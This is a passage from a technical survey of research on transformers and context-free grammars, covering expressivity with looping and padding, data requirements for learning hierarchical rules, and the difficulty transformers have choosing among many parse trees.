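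A looped transformer can recognize true Boolean formulas without padding if they are written in postfix notation, where each operator follows its operands (1 0 ∨ instead of 1 ∨ 0). Each part of the formula then has its own token, whose hidden state can store that part's value, and about log N loops are enough to evaluate the whole formula.

### Training looped and padded networks

Jerad and colleagues also trained transformers to tell strings in a language from strings outside it. Each network had three pairs of layers and 1.2 million parameters. The looped versions repeated the middle pair log N times, and the fixed-depth version used it once. They trained on a million strings of up to 50 tokens and were tested on 2,000 strings of up to 500 tokens. For most languages, the strings to reject were either random or grammatical strings with a few edits. For Boolean formulas, they were well-formed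 but false. These are the best accuracies from five training runs, in percent:

| Language | Fixed depth | Looped | Looped and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| Brackets, one type | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Brackets, two types | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| Boolean formulas, ordinary notation | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| Boolean formulas, postfix notation | 67 | 75 | 75 |

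The largest improvement, eight points, is on postfix formulas, where the theory predicts that looping should help without padding. The rest of the table fits the theory less well. According to the paper's introduction, the largest gains, four to eight points, are on harder languages, but the simple counting language also gained four points, and formulas in ordinary notation gained only one. With 2,000 test strings, each score has a sampling error of about one point, so the smallest differences mean little.

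The padded networks had only about N blank tokens, far fewer than the N² in the construction for languages like palindromes, so these experiments don't test the padding requirements. The results show how far training can fall short of what a network could do with the right weights. A looped network can evaluate every postfix formula correctly, but the best trained one got a quarter of them wrong. Fixed-depth transformers can recognize balanced brackets of one type, but the trained ones made mistakes on 15% of the longer strings.

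### Which design choices matter

The proofs describe simplified transformers. Jerad and colleagues' model, for example, divides attention equally among the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models use a softmax. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows which of these simplifications change what a padded transformer can recognize.

Numerical precision and depth affect which languages a padded transformer can recognize. With a fixed number of bits per value and fixed depth, it can recognize exactly the languages in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates, so it can't decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. If the number of bits grows with log N, it can recognize everything in TC⁰, and more precision makes no difference. Looping, which repeats the same layers, raises both limits, and adding separate layers would work just as well.

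The type of attention doesn't matter as long as the softmax can become sharper for longer strings, and width doesn't matter once each hidden state has enough bits to tell the positions apart. A string of 512 tokens needs nine bits for this, while GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per position. Svete and colleagues warn that their upper limits may not hold for floating-point arithmetic, which real models use, and they make no claims about what transformers learn in training. They also conjecture that transformers without padding, which include the ones trained on cfg3f, can't recognize everything in these classes.

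*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a padded model of fixed depth can recognize every language in NC¹, including the true Boolean formulas, if it combines attention with a version of Gated DeltaNet, one of the linear models from the architecture comparison. Masked diffusion models generate text by starting from masked positions and filling in several at each step. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that an idealized version, which can choose the positions and revise earlier choices, is equivalent to a padded looped transformer, where the steps correspond to loops and the generated tokens to padding.

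### Parsing one level at a time

None of these limits is an obstacle for layered grammars such as cfg3f. Each such grammar generates a finite language, and its number of levels limits how many steps must run in sequence. A nonterminal's chart entries depend only on entries one level down, so a parser can compute a whole level at once, for spans of every width. The chart for cfg3f's seven levels takes six rounds to complete, whether the string has 64 tokens or 729. Predicting the next token requires a second pass down the levels, for about a dozen steps in total. A recursive grammar sets no limit on the number of rounds, since a tree over 100 tokens can be 99 branchings deep.

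This order of work saves steps, but the model still has to store the chart. Suppose each position holds the entries for spans that end there. In cfg3f, the lowest nonterminals cover 2 or 3 tokens, those one level up cover 4 to 9, and so on until the level just below the root, where they cover 32 to 243. This gives at most 306 combinations of level and width, or 918 entries with three nonterminals per level. GPT-2 small's hidden states have 768 numbers, so a complete chart would be hard to fit, but not obviously impossible.

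Nandakumar and colleagues prove a version of this idea for causal models. For a grammar with d rewriting steps, their transformer has d ordinary layers followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers without attention. For cfg3f, which has six steps, that would be 6 ordinary layers and 37 feed-forward layers. In each ordinary layer, attention gathers the symbols that belong to one parent, and the feed-forward network looks up that parent. The layers without attention then work back down the tree. In one of the paper's examples, a seven-token prefix completes the first of three top-level constituents and part of the second, with one token left over. The network determines which symbol the second constituent must be, then which symbol must come next inside it, and finally which two tokens can follow.

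Zhao and colleagues' construction needs more layers for longer strings, so this one is much shallower. But it has to be wider, with a separate attention head for each tree shape and up to 4cBM² neurons in each of the later feed-forward layers, where c is the number of shapes, B the length of the longest rule and M the largest number of rules on any level. The extra width is modest if there are few shapes. With only one shape, as in Garnier-Brun and colleagues' grammars, a single head per layer is enough. Their construction also uses attention that depends only on position.

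Nandakumar and colleagues say that their bounds predict Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a network can learn such grammars without growing exponentially, but the bounds don't predict this for cfg3f. That grammar has up to about 10⁸⁸ tree shapes, more than it has typical strings, so the construction could be larger than a network that memorized the strings. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover cfg3f, because it requires all the rules for a nonterminal to have the same length, and in cfg3f an 8 can become either 1 2 or 3 1 1.

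The paper also compares its attention heads with those that Allen-Zhu and Li found attending to constituent ends. But its heads depend only on position, so they are more like those of GPT_pos. The theorem's standard of success is also lower, because the network only has to give almost no probability to impossible next tokens. A model of Grammar A that gave c and d a probability of one half each would meet it.

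Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, tested on a very small scale whether trained networks need a separate layer for each level of rules. They trained one-layer and two-layer transformers to predict the last token of four-token strings, using the same random grammars with two levels of rules. When each symbol nearly always used one of a handful of rules, the two networks did equally well. When the probability was spread over more rules, the two-layer network reached the best possible loss, while the one-layer network stalled above it.

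They argue that the second case requires the network to represent the middle level of the tree, which a single layer can't do well enough. This limit applies to networks of that size, because a single layer with a large enough feed-forward network could store the right prediction for each of the 110,592 three-token contexts possible with 48 symbols.

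## How grammatical structure is acquired during training

A network learning a grammar's rules from unlabeled strings has to rely on correlations between tokens. In a context-free grammar, the tokens inside a constituent are related to the tokens outside it only through the constituent's nonterminal. If the nonterminal X can become either "a b" or "c a", and nothing else produces these pairs, both pairs have the same correlations with the rest of the string. A learner could therefore guess that two substrings belong to the same category when the same tokens tend to appear around them.

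### How far correlations reach

*Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) used this idea to predict how much data a network needs. Its grammars come from the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of random layered grammars. Each level has v symbols, each nonterminal has m equally probable rules, and no two rules share a right-hand side. Every rule produces s symbols, so constituent boundaries are always in the same places. The network predicts the last token of a string from all the preceding ones.

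The last token correlates most strongly with tokens that have the same parent, less with those that share only a grandparent, and so on up the tree. Each further level makes the correlation m times weaker. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of strings, so it takes m² times as many strings to detect a correlation that is m times weaker. To use ℓ levels of the tree, a network needs roughly this many training strings:

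P_ℓ = v × m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

For a grammar with v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the formulas give these values:

| Levels used | Earlier tokens used | Training strings needed | Average number of possible last tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 340 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

With three levels, this grammar generates 67 million different strings, so the last threshold is about a fiftieth of the full set. A fourth level would raise the threshold to about 90 million and the number of strings to about 10¹⁵.

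When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on larger and larger sets of strings, the test loss fell in steps near the predicted thresholds. Models with a shorter context window stopped improving after the first steps.

They also tested whether convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position, represent the hidden symbols. They changed the input either by replacing a hidden symbol with another or by keeping the symbol and picking a different rule for it, which also changes the tokens. A representation that encodes only the symbol should change in the first case but not the second. The networks' representations began to behave this way near the predicted training set sizes, one level after another. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the representation no longer depends on the particular tokens. But the researchers had matched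 the networks' architecture to the tree, so the networks didn't have to find any boundaries.

Real text has no known grammar to compare with, but the correlations between its characters also weaken with distance. In transformers trained on Shakespeare and Wikipedia, character by character, the rate at which these correlations weakened predicted how much data a model with a given context window could use before its loss leveled off.

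### Finding constituents of varying length

Parley and colleagues extended the Random Hierarchy Model to trees of varying shape. In their version, each nonterminal has m₂ rules that produce two symbols and m₃ rules that produce three. The rules use a fraction f of all possible pairs and triples, so f controls how ambiguous the grammar is. With f = 1/4, two neighboring symbols that belong to different constituents still have a one in four chance of matching a rule.

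The network is trained to predict the root symbol of a complete string. Each training string is labeled with the correct root symbol, unlike in next-token prediction.

The paper describes an algorithm that uses these labels to recover the rules:

1. For each pair of adjacent tokens, measure how the pair correlates with each possible root symbol.
2. Discard pairs with weak correlations and group the others by their pattern of correlations. Each group contains the two-symbol rules of one nonterminal.
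3. Do the same for triples, after subtracting the correlations that come from the pairs inside them. Assign each triple to the group whose pattern it matches.
4. Use these rules to mark every place where a nonterminal could be, then treat the marked nonterminals as the tokens of the next level and start again.

Ambiguity complicates every step. Two tokens that form a valid pair may also appear side by side when they have different parents, but this can happen under many combinations of parents, whose correlations with the root largely average out. The chart in step 4 also includes false candidates, such as Y over "a b" in "a b c". Parley and colleagues prove that the effect of false candidates on the correlations becomes negligible as the number of symbols grows, so the algorithm recovers all the rules in the limit.

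The triples are the hardest part because there are so many of them. The required number of training strings is, up to a constant factor,

P\* = (2/p₂²)^(L−1) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1)

where L is the number of levels of rules and p₂ is the probability of using a two-symbol rule. With v = 16, f = 1/4 and p₂ = 1/2, each nonterminal has 4 two-symbol rules and 64 three-symbol rules. The formula then gives about 33,000 strings for two levels and a million for three. Each extra level makes a typical string 2.5 times as long and requires 32 times as much data, so the data requirement grows roughly as the 3.8th power of string length. That is steep, but far better than the exponential growth that memorizing would involve.

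Convolutional networks followed the formula closely. The data they needed grew as v² with f = 1/v, where accidental matches are rare, and as v⁵ with f = 1/4 and three levels. At f = 0.6 and 0.8, many strings were compatible with more than one root, and the loss fell to the lowest value that this uncertainty allows. By a rough argument in the paper, such strings become common in deep trees once f exceeds about one half. A tree with N nonterminals has about 2^N possible shapes, and a given shape fits the rules by accident with probability f^N, so the expected number of accidental parses is about (2f)^N.

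Transformers also followed the formula on grammars with two and three levels, but the paper reports this comparison only for f = 1/v, where each nonterminal has a single two-symbol rule and local ambiguity is slight. The results are therefore weak evidence of how transformers learn a grammar as ambiguous as cfg3f. With three levels, a convolutional network designed to mirror the parser's chart needed far less data than the transformer, although the amount it needed grew at the same rate.

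Parley and colleagues offer as a conjecture, not a theorem, that deep networks learn by a similar kind of clustering. The agreement on the amount of data supports it, but any method that depends on the same weak correlations would presumably need a similar amount. There is better evidence that networks need these correlations in some form. The paper cites earlier work on fixed trees in which learning became virtually impossible when the rules were chosen to remove them. A small example of such a grammar, with all rules equally probable, is

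```
P → X X      Q → X Y      X → a a      Y → a b
P → Y Y      Q → Y X      X → b b      Y → b a
```

The root of a four-token string is P if the string has an even number of b's and Q if the number is odd. Knowing any three of the tokens doesn't help predict the root, so a learner that starts from pairs and triples would have no basis for grouping them.

In next-token prediction, the last token could take the place of the label, as it does in Cagnetta and Wyart's work. Parley and colleagues expect longer-range correlations to reveal higher nonterminals here too, but leave the calculation for trees of varying shape to future work.

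### The loss as a sum over subgrammars

*Unraveling Syntax* examines how learning proceeds within a training run. It divides a grammar into subgrammars, each consisting of a nonterminal and everything that nonterminal can produce. One of its test grammars always generates three subgrammars in a row: a's and b's nested around a c, arithmetic expressions, and a run of x's. Special tokens mark where each one begins and ends. (The paper describes its grammars as unambiguous, but this one has a rule of the form A → A + A, so 1 + 2 + 3 has two parse trees.)

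The log probability of a string is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. A model's KL divergence from the grammar therefore splits into one term for each subgrammar, plus terms for the fixed tokens between them. Each term is an average over all the contexts in which the subgrammar can occur. If the model's predictions within a subgrammar don't depend on what came before it, the term is the subgrammar's own divergence multiplied by how often the subgrammar occurs.

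Recursion adds a multiplier. Let E[R] be the expected number of times the root symbol reappears when a rule rewrites it. Under the same assumption about context, the divergence is 1/(1 − E[R]) times what a single rewriting contributes. Take a version of Grammar B with brackets:

```
S → x              (0.6)
S → ( S and S )    (0.4)
```

E[R] is 0.8, as for Grammar B. If one rewriting contributes C to the divergence, the total D satisfies D = C + 0.8D, so D = 5C. A model that gives x a probability of 0.5 at every choice, instead of 0.6, has C = 0.02 and D = 0.10 (in natural logarithms). In the paper's experiment with this kind of grammar, a small transformer's divergence rose steeply as the grammar's probability of x fell toward 0.5, where the multiplier (5 in this example) becomes infinite.

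The multiplier is also the average number of rewritings per string, here three that produce an x and two that produce brackets. Strings get longer at the same rate, so the divergence per token need not increase. The theorem explains why errors add up in recursive grammars, but it doesn't imply that recursion makes each prediction harder to learn.

The researchers plotted the separate terms during training and found that the small transformers improved on all subgrammars at once. The sum formula would also allow a model to learn the subgrammars one after another. They show that parallel learning follows if the training steps that improve the model on one subgrammar never make it worse on another. They believe their transformers satisfy this condition, because even these tiny models are large compared with the grammars, but they haven't tested it.

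### Stages and parallel learning

Parallel learning seems to conflict with Cagnetta and Wyart's finding that models learn in steps, and with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that probes can recover nonterminals near the tokens earlier in training than those near the root. *Unraveling Syntax* says its results differ from Cagnetta and Wyart's because its grammars are recursive and its models predict every token, not just the last.

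The kind of structure each study tracked probably matters at least as much. In the three-part grammar, an opening marker identifies each subgrammar, and a model can learn arithmetic expressions without knowing anything about nested a's and b's, so there is no reason for it to learn one before the other. In the Random Hierarchy Model and cfg3f, the upper levels have no tokens of their own, so a network can identify a higher nonterminal only from the symbols below it.

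Each subgrammar's loss also combines easy predictions with hard ones, so all the curves could fall together even if the network learned each subgrammar from the bottom level up. One could test whether it learns in this order by training a model on cfg3f and measuring its loss separately for each level of the tree that predictions depend on.

Cagnetta and Wyart trained separate models on different amounts of data, so their steps don't directly describe the course of one training run. But Allen-Zhu and Li used fresh strings throughout, so longer training also meant more data. If weaker correlations take more examples to detect, one would expect their probes to succeed first at the levels of the parse tree nearest the tokens, although the formula doesn't cover grammars like cfg3f.

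The steps may not be visible in an overall loss curve. In the example with v = 32 and m = 8, each new level takes 64 times as much data and cuts the remaining reducible error to about a quarter. Over many levels, the steps would follow a smooth curve, with error roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of data. Predicting every token would blur the steps further, because different positions depend on different levels.

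### Training on a subgrammar first

If models don't learn subgrammars in sequence on their own, making them do so might help. *Unraveling Syntax* compared transformers trained only on a full grammar with others trained on one subgrammar for their first epochs (passes through the training data). Both groups trained for the same total number of epochs.

Some two-layer models reached a lower final loss when they were trained on a subgrammar first, even though they spent less time on the full grammar. Four-layer models didn't benefit. The models also retained what they had learned about the subgrammar, whether it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the full strings.

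Pretraining had a clearer effect on the models' internal representations. The researchers trained 30 two-layer models from different random starting points on a grammar resembling the Python programming language, and measured how similar their representations were on a scale from 0 to 1. In the attention layers, average similarity was higher with 20 epochs of pretraining (0.303) than without (0.249). In the feed-forward layers, it was slightly lower with pretraining (0.511) than without (0.535). The pretrained models' attention layers also more clearly separated strings that contained the subgrammar from strings that didn't.

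The paper concludes that pretraining makes representations reflect the grammar's structure better. The separation of strings supports this to some extent. Similarity between models is weaker evidence, because models that begin with the same narrow task may become similar without representing constituents any better.

### Choosing between a hierarchical and a linear rule

Training data often fit more than one rule. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) studied which rule transformers learn in such cases. In one of its five tasks, a model turns statements into questions, such as "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" A hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, while a linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. In all the training questions, the main verb's auxiliary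 is also the first one, so the data fit both rules.

The rules form different questions from "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The training data included statements like the first only in a copying task, so the models' answers show which rule they learned.

The researchers compared five training objectives. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on familiar kinds of sentences, but only language modeling, which predicts every token of both the statement and the question, consistently gave good results on the new kind. Its accuracy on English questions averaged about 75% over five training runs, with some runs perfect and others much lower. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, also learned the hierarchical rule with language modeling but not when training scored only the question, so the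 preference for that rule doesn't depend on the transformer architecture.

One of the other objectives used the same kind of transformer but counted only errors in the question. The best version reached 60% on English questions, and some versions did as well as language modeling on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones. So also predicting the input sentence seems to help, but it isn't always necessary.

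The correct behavior appeared long after the models had mastered the familiar sentences. To find out what happened in between, Ahuja and colleagues searched for subnetworks by switching off attention heads without changing any other weights. After 15,000 training steps, one full network got 30% of the new sentences right. Using 100 of these sentences to guide the search, they found a subnetwork in it that got 100% right, and another that followed the linear rule and got none right.

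A linear subnetwork could be found from about step 6,000 and a hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full network's accuracy on the new sentences was still only 5%. Both remained until the end of training. The same search failed in untrained networks, so it wasn't simply creating the rules by choosing heads. A network can thus contain the parts needed for a hierarchical rule well before its behavior shows it. (These parts need not amount to a parser, since choosing the right auxiliary requires much less than a full parse tree.)

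The linear and hierarchical subnetworks both persisted because the original 100,000 training examples fit both rules. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the full network soon generalized perfectly, and they could no longer find a linear subnetwork. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, they found no hierarchical subnetwork.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language modeling favors the hierarchical rule, even though "move the first auxiliary" sounds simpler, because the model has to predict the whole sentence. A grammar of nested phrases can describe many dependencies between words at once, whereas a linear account may need a separate rule for each. They tested this on a simpler task, in which verbs must agree with their subjects. They compared hierarchical grammars with regular grammars, which generate sentences from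 left to right without nesting, and scored each grammar on how simple it was and how well it fit the training data. Transformers generalized hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored higher, and failed to do so on a dataset where the regular grammar scored higher.

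## Grammars with several parses for one string

Most of the grammars in these experiments give nearly every complete string a single parse tree. Many other grammars, including any realistic grammar of English, are globally ambiguous, which changes what a transformer has to compute. In *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman found that transformers parse much worse as global ambiguity increases.

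### Counting trees and measuring uncertainty

In Grammar B (S → S S with probability 0.4, S → a with probability 0.6), every way of grouping a string of a's into nested pairs is a parse tree. To count the trees for n tokens, split the string in two, multiply the number of trees for the left part by the number for the right part, and add up the results for every possible split:

trees(n) = trees(1) × trees(n − 1) + trees(2) × trees(n − 2) + … + trees(n − 1) × trees(1)

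A string of one or two tokens has one tree, a string of three has two, a string of four has five, and a string of ten has 4,862. In long strings, each extra token multiplies the number of trees by almost four.

A count treats all trees alike, even if one is far more probable than the rest. Tree entropy takes the probabilities into account. For a string x with parse trees t, it is

H(x) = −Σ P(t | x) × log₂ P(t | x)

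where P(t | x) is the probability of the tree divided by the probability of the string. The tree entropy of a grammar is the average of H(x) over the strings it generates. The two trees for "a a a" are equally probable, so P(t | x) is 0.5 for both, and the tree entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. "Book the dinner flight" also has two trees, but the sensible one has 78% of the probability, so its tree entropy is only about three quarters of a bit.

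All the trees for a string are equally probable under Grammar B because they use the same rules the same number of times. A string's tree entropy is therefore the base-2 logarithm of its number of trees, which is 12.2 bits for a string of ten tokens. The average for the whole grammar is about 2.5 bits, although 74% of its strings are "a" or "a a" and have zero entropy. The 5% of strings with more than ten tokens contribute over two thirds of the average.

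Length has a similar effect in English. *Monte Carlo Syntax Marginals for Exploring and Using Dependency Parses* (2018) sampled 100 parses for each of about 2,000 sentences from a probabilistic dependency parser, which links words in pairs instead of grouping them into constituents. The entropy of these parses generally rose with sentence length.

### Adding up the trees or choosing one

With several trees for one string, the most probable tree can point to a different answer from all the trees together. A small grammar shows how:

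```
Grammar C:   S → X c     (0.4)      Y → P a   (0.5)
             S → Y d     (0.6)      Y → a P   (0.5)
             X → a a a   (1)        P → a a   (1)
```

The grammar generates "a a a c", which has one tree with probability 0.4, and "a a a d", which has two trees with probability 0.3 each. The most probable single analysis of "a a a" is X, which leads to c, but d is the more probable next token because the two analyses with Y add up to 0.6. A parser that returns the best tree needs only the most probable analysis, while a language model has to add up the probabilities of all the analyses that lead to each token. If it kept only the best analysis of the prefix, it would wrongly predict c.

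The same chart can serve both purposes, with a sum or a maximum in each entry. Parley and colleagues point out that when a string is compatible with only one root symbol, a simpler chart, which records only whether each entry is possible, is enough to identify that symbol. A network that identifies the root symbol perfectly on such strings therefore need not be computing probabilities.

A chart is also safer than a list of trees because, as *P(Expression|Grammar)* (2022) notes, some grammars give a single string infinitely many trees. For example, a derivation can apply the rule S → S any number of times, which makes the tree taller without changing the string.

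Causal language models need to sum over parses even when each complete string has only one tree, because a prefix can still have several analyses. Parley found signs that transformers weigh such analyses correctly. In the experiment, the last three tokens of a string could form one constituent, or the last two could form a constituent of their own. Given the two tokens before the last, each reading allowed about two final tokens. The test strings all followed the three-token reading, so a model that used only that reading could reach a loss of about 1 bit. A model that had to average over both readings could do no better than about 1.75 bits, which is less than 2 because the readings sometimes allow the same token. Early in training, the transformers' loss was close to 1.75 bits. It fell toward 1 bit at the stage when a probe could identify the preceding constituent, which makes the three-token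 reading nearly certain.

For next-token prediction, global ambiguity only means that some uncertainty never goes away. It causes more trouble for probes. In "a a a d", the first token is below P in one tree but not in the other, so if the labels come from the tree that generated the string, even a perfect probe will be wrong about that token half the time.

The remedy is to train the probe to predict probabilities, as Zhao and colleagues did for whether a span is a constituent. The probe would still miss part of the structure. P covers tokens 1–2 and tokens 2–3 with probability one half each, but you can't tell from these probabilities alone that exactly one of the two constituents must be present.

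### Training transformers to find the best tree

Khalighinejad and colleagues generated random PCFGs with 20 nonterminals, 5,000 terminals and 100, 400 or 800 binary rules. They adjusted the rule probabilities so that sentence lengths resembled those in the Penn Treebank. Twenty nonterminals can form 400 ordered pairs, so each pair is the right-hand side of 0.25 rules on average in a grammar with 100 rules, and of two rules in a grammar with 800. With 800 rules, a parser can therefore combine almost any two neighboring constituents.

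These transformers learned from parse trees, unlike the language models in earlier sections. A CKY parser supplied the most probable tree for each of about 200,000 training sentences. The researchers arrived at that number by adding data until performance stopped improving. The sentences had at most 30 tokens and averaged 18. Another 2,000 sentences were held out.

A small classifier on top of a BERT-like network takes as input half of the hidden state at a span's first token and half of the hidden state at its last. It labels the span with one of the nonterminals or "not a constituent". The program keeps the n − 1 spans with the highest scores, because a binary tree over n tokens has n − 1 constituents of two or more tokens. Because the classifier labels every span separately, the running time grows with the square of the sentence's length instead of its cube.

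The table gives F1 scores against the CKY tree. The numbers in brackets are log-probability gaps, which measure how much less probable the predicted trees were than the best ones.

| | 100 rules | 400 rules | 800 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree entropy | 0.35 | 3.99 | 9.74 |
| CKY | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Transformer | 98.3 (0.04) | 87.9 (0.29) | 74.8 (0.45) |
| With shared layers | 98.6 (0.03) | 89.9 (0.19) | 79.9 (0.29) |
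| With shared layers and copy gate | 99.0 (0.02) | 89.4 (0.21) | 78.6 (0.31) |
| With shared layers and gradient decoding | 99.1 (0.01) | 91.1 (0.17) | 81.8 (0.28) |

The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm for tree entropy. An entropy of 9.74 corresponds to about 17,000 equally likely trees if the logarithm is natural, or about 860 if it is base 2.

CKY scores 100 here by definition, because its own tree is the reference. The plain transformer scores 74.8 on the 800-rule grammar, 25.2 points lower. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on synthetic sentences, the best probe came much closer to the exact algorithm, scoring 73.7 against 81.6.

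A network with shared layers repeats one operation, much as a parser applies the same step to longer and longer spans. Sharing layers cut the parameters from 89.6 million to 11.1 million but raised F1 on the most ambiguous grammar by five points. Adding the copy gate, which lets a position pass through a layer unchanged, to shared layers helped only on the least ambiguous grammar.

Gradient decoding is based on the connection between parsing and derivatives that Eisner's paper explains, applied to the log probability of the best tree instead of the string's total probability. If an entry belongs to the best tree, a small increase in its log score raises the best tree's log probability by the same amount, so the derivative is 1. If it doesn't, the derivative is 0. The derivatives therefore mark exactly the constituents of the best tree. (When two trees tie, as they do for "a a a", the derivative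 isn't defined, and a program can return either tree.)

To imitate this, the network averages its final hidden states and computes a single score for the sentence from the average. Backpropagation then gives the derivatives of that score with respect to the hidden states at each token. The span classifier takes these derivatives, averaged over the layers, as input in place of the hidden states. The method only resembles CKY, because the score isn't constrained to equal the log probability of the best tree. It added another 1.9 points on the hardest grammar, though part of the gain may come from the extra computation in the backward pass. Gradient decoding also removes most of the network's speed advantage over CKY. With batches of 128 sentences, the network parsed 1,632 sentences per second with gradient decoding and 2,161 without it, compared with 1,576 for CKY.

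Khalighinejad and colleagues also tried masked training on 500,000 sentences from the 800-rule grammar before training on trees. This raised the plain transformer's score from 74.8 to 78.1 but slightly lowered the scores of the versions with shared layers. Masked prediction rewards a network for summing over trees, while parsing requires taking the maximum, which may partly explain the limited benefit.

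### How bad the wrong trees are

F1 can be low even when the network's tree is as probable as the CKY tree. Suppose the CKY tree for "a a a" groups the first two tokens, the network's tree groups the last two, and the trees are equally probable. Only one of the network's two predicted constituents, the full string, matches, so F1 is 50.

The log-probability gap corrects for this. It is the log probability of the CKY tree minus that of the predicted tree, divided by the number of rules in the tree, so for "a a a" it would be zero. Because the gap is averaged over rules, the small measured values correspond to large differences in probability between whole trees. A tree over 18 tokens uses 35 rules, 17 to join constituents and 18 to produce tokens. If the logarithms are natural, a gap of 0.45 per rule makes the best tree about seven million times as probable as the predicted one. With gradient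 decoding, the factor is still about 18,000.

A few very bad trees can dominate these averages, however. The networks sometimes used rules that the grammar doesn't contain, and the researchers gave such rules a probability of about one in 100,000 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Replacing a rule of probability 1/40 with an impossible one adds nearly 8 to a sentence's total, so two such mistakes per sentence would account for the whole gap of 0.45. The networks could therefore have chosen trees nearly as probable as the best in many sentences and impossible trees in others. The paper doesn't report what share of predicted trees were nearly as probable as the best, which would show whether this happened.

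### Do these transformers run CKY?

Khalighinejad and colleagues infer from the falling scores that their transformers don't implement anything like CKY. Exact CKY finds the most probable tree however many parses a string has, so the results do rule out a network that runs it exactly and outputs the tree it finds. An approximate version is harder to rule out, because its accuracy would also fall with ambiguity. Small errors in the chart don't matter when one tree is much more probable than the rest, but they can change which tree scores highest when there are thousands. However, the trees it chose would usually be almost as probable as the best one, so the large log-probability gaps are evidence against an approximate version too.

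The classifier could also be at fault, because it labels spans independently. Even if the hidden states contained a good chart, it could choose spans that partially overlap or labels that no rule connects. For "a a a a" under Grammar B, each of the five possible constituents of two or three tokens appears in two of the five trees. A classifier with no information about which tree to choose would give each span a probability of 40% and have no basis for picking two that belong to the same tree.

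Labeling spans independently doesn't always reduce accuracy. With a pretrained BERT, the same method scored 95.6 on the Penn Treebank and was about twice as fast as a similar parser that combines its span scores with CKY, which scored 95.5. But the annotators' tree may usually be clear from the sentence, so that independent decisions tend to agree. To check the classifier's role in the random grammars, one could give its span scores to a CKY parser that allows only the grammar's rules. If F1 rose to nearly 100, the hidden states must have contained most of the necessary information.

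The experiment doesn't fully separate ambiguity from the number of rules, because the hardest grammar had eight times as many binary rules as the easiest. Khalighinejad and colleagues report that grammars with more nonterminals, which are less ambiguous, showed the same pattern with slightly higher scores. This suggests that ambiguity itself matters, but the paper gives no figures for those grammars. The main results come from only three grammars, with one training run for each model. The researchers limit their conclusion to their setting and say that other architectures or training losses might do much better.

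Even a firm negative result would apply only to finding the best tree. A language model could compute inside probabilities perfectly and still fail this test, because next-token prediction doesn't require it to choose a tree.

### Comparison with Allen-Zhu and Li

The results of Allen-Zhu and Li and those of Khalighinejad and colleagues are both consistent with transformers that handle local ambiguity well but struggle to choose one tree among many. Their conclusions seem to conflict because Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that transformers largely mimic dynamic programming, but the grammars they probed have mostly unique parses, so their tree entropy is close to zero. Of Khalighinejad and colleagues' grammars, the one with tree entropy closest to zero had a value of 0.35, and the plain transformer scored 98.3 on it.

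Other differences make the studies hard to compare directly. Allen-Zhu and Li used layered grammars and trained their models on 4.9 billion tokens without parse trees. The random PCFGs have no layers, and the training sets generated from them contained about 3.6 million tokens, with a parse tree for each sentence.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models also did well on the globally ambiguous cfg8 and cfg0 families, but the paper reports only accuracy for these. Accuracy is an easier test when a grammar is globally ambiguous, because a string counts as correct if any tree fits it. For example, a model of Grammar C that left out one of the two trees for "a a a d" would give c a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, instead of 40%, but every string it generated would still be grammatical. KL divergence would detect this error, and it doesn't require unique parses because the true next-token probabilities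 already include all the trees.

### Ambiguity in newer experiments

Parley and colleagues measure global ambiguity in their random grammars as the entropy of the root symbol given the string. It grows with f, the fraction of possible pairs and triples that the rules use. For two levels of rules and a large vocabulary, their formula gives 0.009 bits at f = 1/4, 0.18 bits at 0.6 and 0.49 bits at 0.8.

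The convolutional networks reached the lowest possible loss at f = 0.6 and 0.8, which requires giving the competing root symbols their correct probabilities, and these depend on sums over trees. But these grammars are only mildly ambiguous. With two levels of rules, no string has more than three trees. Different trees for the same string nearly always have different roots, so the entropy of the root is almost the same as the tree entropy. The highest entropy, 0.49 bits (0.34 nats), is about the same as that of the least ambiguous grammar in Khalighinejad and colleagues' experiment. The paper also tested transformers only at low values of f.

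The transformers in Parley's later experiment matched the exact inside-outside algorithm, but their grammar had f = 1/4. Complete strings almost always have a single tree up to about f = 3/8, so the match is evidence about local rather than global ambiguity. Global ambiguity also makes the task harder in theory, since the constructions in *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* need far more padding for ambiguous languages than for unambiguous ones.

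Repeating Parley's experiment with f = 0.6 or more and several levels of rules would test transformers on strings with many trees while keeping an exact standard of comparison. The most informative strings would be like Grammar C's, where the most probable tree favors one final token and the sum over trees favors another. A network could memorize the right answer for Grammar C, but not for a grammar with far more strings than the training data contain. If its predictions on new strings matched the sum, it couldn't be relying on the most probable tree alone.

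## Deep recursion and center embedding

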